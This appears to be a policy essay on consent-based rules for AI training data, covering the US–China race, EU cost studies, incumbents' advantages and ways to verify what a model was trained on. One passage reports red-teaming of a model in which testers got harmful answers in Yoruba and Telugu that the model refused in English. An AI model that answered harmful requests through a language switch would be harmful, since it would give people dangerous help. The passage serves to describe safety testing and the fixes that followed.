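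A developer that adopts the rule alone and falls behind may be tempted to catch up by compromising on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that companies could respond similarly, though they may behave differently from volunteers in a game.

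Consent also doesn't change what a model can learn from a text. A toxicology paper under CC BY explains poisons as clearly as one behind a paywall, and an old newspaper contains the same prejudices after its copyright expires.

How a model responds to dangerous requests depends heavily on later training. Microsoft AI (2026) had testers try more than 2,170 scenarios meant to draw harmful answers from MAI-Thinking-1. It used the results to improve the safety training, and successful attacks in the categories it prioritized fell by about 22%. Outside testers found that the model gave answers in languages such as Yoruba and Telugu that it reliably refused to give in English, so Microsoft added safety examples in those languages. A permission-only developer would have to do the same work with less revenue to pay for it.

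None of this tests the effect of consent directly. To do that, researchers could train one 7-billion-parameter model on the Comma dataset and another on FineWeb, give both the same safety training, and count how often each helps with harmful requests. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

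## What changes if a country, or every developer, must follow the rule?

A law that binds every developer in a country can remove the disadvantage that developers already following the rule have against domestic rivals. Foreign rivals could still train on web data. The effect on competition therefore depends on whether one country, the few that lead in AI, or every country adopts the rule.

No major AI country enforces permission-only training. Europe may be the most likely place for it to start. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for an additional licensing framework and stronger control for authors and publishers, according to the economist Oscar Guinea in Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*. *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* (Palstra, 2026) reports that 73% to 87% of respondents in six EU countries oppose companies training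 AI on personal data without asking first, even if people can opt out later. A campaign group commissioned the poll, which didn't ask about copyright, but the results suggest an opt-in rule could be popular.

A rule for European developers alone would barely change competition among the leading AI developers, because they are American, but a US rule would change it a lot.

### OpenAI's argument about China

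In March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, submitted the company's proposals for the White House's AI plan. He argued that Chinese developers probably have all the data that American developers have and are unlikely to respect foreign copyright. A stricter US rule would take text away from American developers only, and authors would gain little because Chinese developers would still train on their work. If American companies lost fair use while Chinese companies had unrestricted access to data, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

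The US Department of Justice makes a milder version of this argument. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in September in the litigation against OpenAI, warns that compulsory licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that "do not consistently respect U.S. intellectual property law". The department takes no position on whether licensing would threaten the industry's existence.

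We can check the stronger claim using the estimated delays for a well-funded permission-only developer. Suppose American developers are six months ahead when the rule takes effect, and effective compute grows 50-fold a year.

| Estimate of the capability cost | Delay | Position after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 months | 4 months ahead |
| Middle | 7 months | 1 month behind |
| High | 16 months | 10 months behind |

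So American developers could well lose the lead under a US rule, and in the middle and high cases they would fall a further four or five months behind each year. That supports Lehane's worry, though not his claim that the race would be over. The pace of AI worldwide would change much less. Once Chinese developers were in front, the best model available anywhere would arrive at most six months later than it would without the rule.

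Lehane also says the EU's opt-out helps China, but his argument here is much weaker, because Fan and colleagues found that honouring the refusals of early 2025 caused no measurable loss of general ability.

### How free are Chinese developers?

Chinese AI developers are closer to "unfettered" in practice than in law. Cai and Qiu (2026) explain in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, a compliance guide for AI developers, that China's Copyright Law has a closed list of uses that need no permission, and that AI training isn't on it. The statute gives judges none of the freedom that US judges have under fair use. Three other Chinese lawyers, Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), think in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that loading and storing works for training may well infringe the right of reproduction.

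Chinese courts have so far avoided that conclusion. In February 2024 a Guangzhou court held a website liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but didn't rule on the training. That September a Hangzhou court considered a platform where users could fine-tune image models on Ultraman pictures. It said training can be reasonable use unless there is evidence that it aims to reproduce the original expression, interferes with normal use of the work or unreasonably harms the owner. The appeal court upheld the result without reviewing that point. In April 2026 a Shanghai court held that training a small add-on model on pictures of a cartoon character infringes the reproduction right only if the model then produces something substantially similar.

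The Guangzhou court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and the Hangzhou court 30,000 yuan, both tiny sums by American standards. Users had supplied the pictures in these cases, and Cai and Qiu say the rulings can't settle what happens when a developer pretrains on works it collected itself.

China hasn't settled the question either. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes. They allow training on publicly available personal data within reasonable bounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, is working on comprehensive AI legislation.

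The US government has gone further in the developers' favour, though not all of its officials agree. Albanese (2026) points out in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the Justice Department's position conflicts with the view of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. The department replied that her view doesn't "warrant deference". Neither government seems likely to require permission soon.

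### Chips, licences and access to the market

One reply to the China argument is that chips matter more than text. OpenAI evidently thinks chips matter a great deal, because Lehane's letter also asked for strict controls on chip exports to China. At 50-fold growth, having a ninth of a rival's compute puts a developer seven months behind, the same as the middle estimate for a permission rule. American developers with nine times the compute of their Chinese rivals could therefore adopt the rule and stay level, but only for a short time. When permitted text runs out, extra compute adds little to pretraining, while a Chinese developer would still gain from every chip it could get.

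Another reply is that developers can increasingly buy the data they need. Cailian Press' *大模型“吃”了全网的语料* (2026) describes a reported plan by Apple to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on news text, paying publishers when Siri uses their work. That would help with recent news. The copyright scholar Sag accepts that a market is developing for concentrated sources such as Reddit, but doesn't expect one for the trillions of tokens that the strongest models need. His view is supported by the fact that filling the shortage at the rates for books and newspapers would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments could also add some text by digitising public records, as OpenAI has proposed. This would help permission-only developers most.

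A country can keep its developers from being undercut at home by applying its rule to every model sold there, wherever the model was trained. The preamble to the EU's AI Act takes this approach to copyright. If the United States did the same, a Chinese company could sell a model there only if it had trained the model on consented or openly licensed data. American developers would still be at a disadvantage in other countries, and Americans would have weaker models to use. Anyone could also still download a Chinese model whose parameters are public. In 2025 OpenAI wanted the US government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American developers, so it would probably oppose such a rule in other countries.

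### What would Europe lose?

Several recent studies estimate the cost of stricter data rules in euros. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published one of them, *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), in September 2026 with funding from Meta. The study compares the rules in the United States, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Italy and Poland, considers how much negotiation and uncertainty each type of rule creates for developers, and estimates potential EU output in 2035 under three of those types.

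| Rule | Extra potential GDP by 2035, compared with opt-in |
|---|---|
| No restriction on data mining | €1,200 billion |
| Opt-out, as now | €942 billion |
| Opt-in | 0 |

Biga argues that under an opt-in rule, so many owners could block a project that nobody could make full use of the text, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He also expects developers to move to countries with looser rules. He defends the current opt-out rule as a compromise, as long as software can read the owners' refusals.

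The €942 billion figure depends on the assumption that opt-in would slow AI substantially. As a rough check, suppose the gains from AI build up evenly to €1,200 billion over ten years. A delay that stayed at seven months would cost about €70 billion of output in the tenth year. If the delay instead grew from seven months by four months a year for nine years, the loss that year would be about €430 billion. Both estimates assume that European businesses can use only permission-only models. If the rule bound European developers but let businesses use American models, most of the loss would disappear, because most of the gain comes from using AI rather than training it.

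The €258 billion that Biga attributes to the opt-out also looks high. It is more than a fifth of the total gain, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments on refusals. The figure would be easier to defend as a forecast of the effect if many more sites refuse.

Industry also funded two other studies that reach similar conclusions. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), commissioned by Google and the technology trade association CCIA Europe, puts Europe's total gain from AI at €1,200 billion a year under the current opt-out and finds that €600 billion of it depends on commercial data mining. Biga reaches the €1,200 billion figure only with no restriction at all. Google and CCIA Europe also paid for an estimate by Germany's ifo Institute. Radar Digital's *Germany may lose €155 billion with AI restrictions, ifo says* reports that less efficient AI systems account for €75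 billion of that possible yearly loss. Public First modelled how four possible rules would affect Britain's economic growth by 2035. The think tank Bruegel (2025) considers even the EU's present copyright limits on training data unwarranted and costly.

Some economists expect much smaller gains from AI. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add roughly 1% to US output over ten years, while Implement expects 8% for Europe. His figure is probably too low, because AI has improved a lot since then. But if his estimate held for Europe, the entire gain there would be around €150 billion, so a data rule could not cost Europe €942 billion.

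### Does the rule protect the largest companies?

The yearly bill for the library and newspapers priced earlier is about a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, but more than 13 times the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. The US Department of Justice warns that licensing would leave the largest technology companies with an oligopoly and subsidise old media companies. Guinea similarly argues in Encompass that large American companies can absorb the fees, but a European startup adapting a model to save airlines fuel can't. His example is weak because such a startup mainly needs flight and maintenance records, which it would have to get from the airlines anyway.

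Critics raised the same objection to AB 412, a California bill that would have required much less. Developers would have had to document the copyrighted works they trained on and let owners find out whether theirs were among them. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in a hearing recorded by CalMatters that it "does not say whether or how models can be trained" and requires no payment.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, considers even that impossible. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, and companies can register software without showing the code to the public. A forum post may not show who owns it. The bill covered anyone who makes a generative model available to Californians, including a hobbyist who adapts someone else's model and doesn't know what it was trained on. EFF expects large companies to hire lawyers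 and compliance staff, and small developers to give up. In EFF's letter to the legislature, Alajaji (2026) adds that federal copyright law may bar states from passing such a bill.

The California Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). A third Senate committee held it back on 13 August (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 412*, 2026).

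EFF is right about the hobbyist, though lawmakers could fix that problem by placing the disclosure duty on whoever pretrained the model. Its argument is less convincing for developers that train with permission. The Comma and GPT-NL teams are small, but they already know where their text came from because they had to check it. Disclosure would burden them far less than it would burden a company with billions of scraped pages.

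Free copying can favour large companies too. If everyone can take the same text, the companies with the most chips, staff and users will win. The largest companies also have text that others can't freely take, such as Google's YouTube data and Meta's private user data. While courts are still deciding what counts as fair use, developers also need enough money to survive being wrong about it. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and carry on, but Ross Intelligence closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of its lawsuit.

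Whether a permission rule concentrates the market depends a lot on how owners charge. Large upfront fees keep newcomers out. A share of revenue, as in GPT-NL's contract, costs a newcomer almost nothing until it has customers. Exclusive contracts would be the most harmful, because a rich company could buy the rights to the best archives and shut everyone else out.

### What happens to models that already exist?

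Lawmakers usually write rules that apply only to future conduct. If a permission rule covered only new copying from the web, companies with strong models would keep them and could have them write worked problems, stories and explanations, then grade the results and train successors on that material. A newcomer couldn't do this with the best models, because most companies' contracts forbid it. It could use a model that anyone may download, but that model would usually be weaker.

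How much this matters depends on what else the rule covers.

| What the rule covers | Companies with existing models | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| New copying only | Keep their models and train successors on their output | Permitted text, plus output from downloadable models |
| New copying and output from unlicensed models | Keep selling old models, but start again for the next one | Permitted text only |
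| Existing models as well | Withdraw them or license what they were trained on | Permitted text only |

Existing companies could keep their advantage indefinitely under the narrowest version of the rule, but under the middle version it would wear off. At the middle estimate of the capability cost, a factor of nine, a newcomer with as much compute as the old model used would match that model in about 11 months if software improved tenfold a year and extra chips added nothing. That delay is long enough for the newcomer to lose many customers.

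But the middle version would be hard to enforce. AI-written text is now all over the web, including on openly licensed pages, and a company could pass off its own model's output as the work of paid writers.

Authorities have ordered companies to delete existing models before. The Hangzhou court ordered the platform to delete the infringing Ultraman model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. But the Ultraman model was a small add-on, and Everalbum was a minor company. A judge would be far more reluctant to switch off a model that hundreds of millions of people use, and nobody could recall the copies of a downloadable one. Requiring companies to pay for continued use seems more realistic than deletion.

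Disclosure rules can more easily cover models that have already been released. The EU gives developers until August 2027 to publish training summaries for models released before August 2025. California already requires some documentation for systems on the market, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

### If the leading AI countries agree

If the United States and China both required permission, the rule would no longer favour Chinese developers over American ones. The leader's margin would probably change little at first, provided both countries enforced the rule equally and had similar amounts of permitted text. Newcomers in both countries would pay as much for licences as before, but would no longer compete with an unlicensed rival in the other country.

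Developers elsewhere would gain on the leaders. A developer in a third country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is 14 months behind at 50-fold annual growth. If the rule delays the leaders by seven months, the gap shrinks to seven months. If the leaders then slip by four or five months a year, the outsider catches up in about a year and a half, as long as its own compute keeps growing fivefold a year. The United States and its allies could prevent this by refusing to sell it chips, or both governments could keep its models out of their markets. Without such measures, the agreement would slow AI for only a year or two, and some developers would move abroad.

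A treaty could build on the Berne Convention, which most countries have joined. The convention limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its author. Governments could agree that commercial AI training fails this test. Each government would still need to know whether the others were complying, and a government that wants its own developers to outcompete foreign ones has little reason to investigate them.

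The EU's experience shows that checking what a model was trained on is hard even when the law requires disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. The official template asks for the main datasets and, for scraped text, the largest 10% of web domains. That would expose a developer that claims to use no scraped text but lists thousands of news sites. It wouldn't reveal the use of a single novel, or of a small blog outside the largest 10%. Adobe could comply while giving only a very wide range for its hours of video, and Microsoft could comply without naming its private suppliers. In *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons told the European Commission in October that the EU still needs to develop ways of putting the template into practice. It also complained that the EU has no agreed standard for opt-outs, and proposed a public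 registry.

Outsiders can also test the model itself. If it continues the opening of a novel word for word for several pages, it almost certainly trained on the novel. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that even the largest models hadn't memorised most of the books in the study. A model's failure to recite a book is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't train on it.

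More sensitive tests measure how well the model predicts a passage, since models tend to predict text slightly better if they have trained on it. Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests in 2024 on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and found that most did barely better than guessing. The difference is hard to detect because models usually train on a passage only once or a few times, and a new article may resemble thousands of old ones.

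Weak evidence from single passages adds up if an owner has enough text. Suppose a test flags 55% of the passages a model has trained on and 45% of similar passages it hasn't. A blogger with 50 posts would expect about 28 flags if the model trained on them and 23 if it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. A publisher with 10,000 articles would expect 5,500 or 4,500, and chance would rarely move the total by more than 100. Such tests help large publishers far more than individual authors. They also need comparison text that the model can't have trained on, and they fail if the developer trained on paraphrases.

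Inspection would work better than testing from outside. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023 that a developer save copies of its model during training and give them to an inspector along with the data. The inspector could repeat short stretches of the training and check that the results match. This could show which text went into a model, but someone would still have to check that the developer had permission to use it. Two governments that distrust each other might accept such inspections to control weapons, but they seem less likely to hand over their best models to protect novelists.

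### If every developer is bound

If every developer follows the rule, two companies that lose the same amount of capability stay in the same order. At 50-fold annual growth, a company with four times the other's compute is about four months ahead, and its lead would be the same just after the rule took effect.

Once permitted text ran short, the leader's extra chips would add little to pretraining, so its margin could shrink. Companies with more permitted text would gain. By the formula for repeated text, having twice as much permitted text is worth four times the compute. The companies that gain might be those that can afford the most licences or have the most users willing to share their conversations, and many of these are today's leaders. Newcomers would no longer face rivals that use the web for free, but they would still have to compete with existing models unless the rule covered those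 too.

The rule would slow progress more clearly than it would change developers' relative positions. In the middle estimate, developers would lose seven months of progress at once. After that, effective compute for pretraining would grow about 13-fold a year instead of 50-fold, because only better software and the slow growth of permitted text would still add to it. Since ln 13 / ln 50 is 0.66, pretraining would advance at about two thirds of its former pace, or between about 40% and 75% across Epoch AI's full range for software progress. Overall progress would slow less, because practice on problems with checkable answers depends less on web text, and developers that scrape the web will eventually run short of text too.

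Whether that is a loss depends on what a person expects from AI. The US Department of Justice warns that limiting training would hold back scientific breakthroughs, and Biga treats slower AI as lost output. People who might have benefited from an earlier medical discovery would agree with them. Others want a delay. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, so that safety research and regulation could catch up. An illustrator whose work AI is replacing might also welcome a few more years.

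The rule would be a poorly targeted way to slow the development of dangerous AI. Models trained only on permitted data lose the most in everyday common sense and recent news, and little or nothing in programming. The ability to break into computer systems or help build a successor model depends much more on programming than on common sense.
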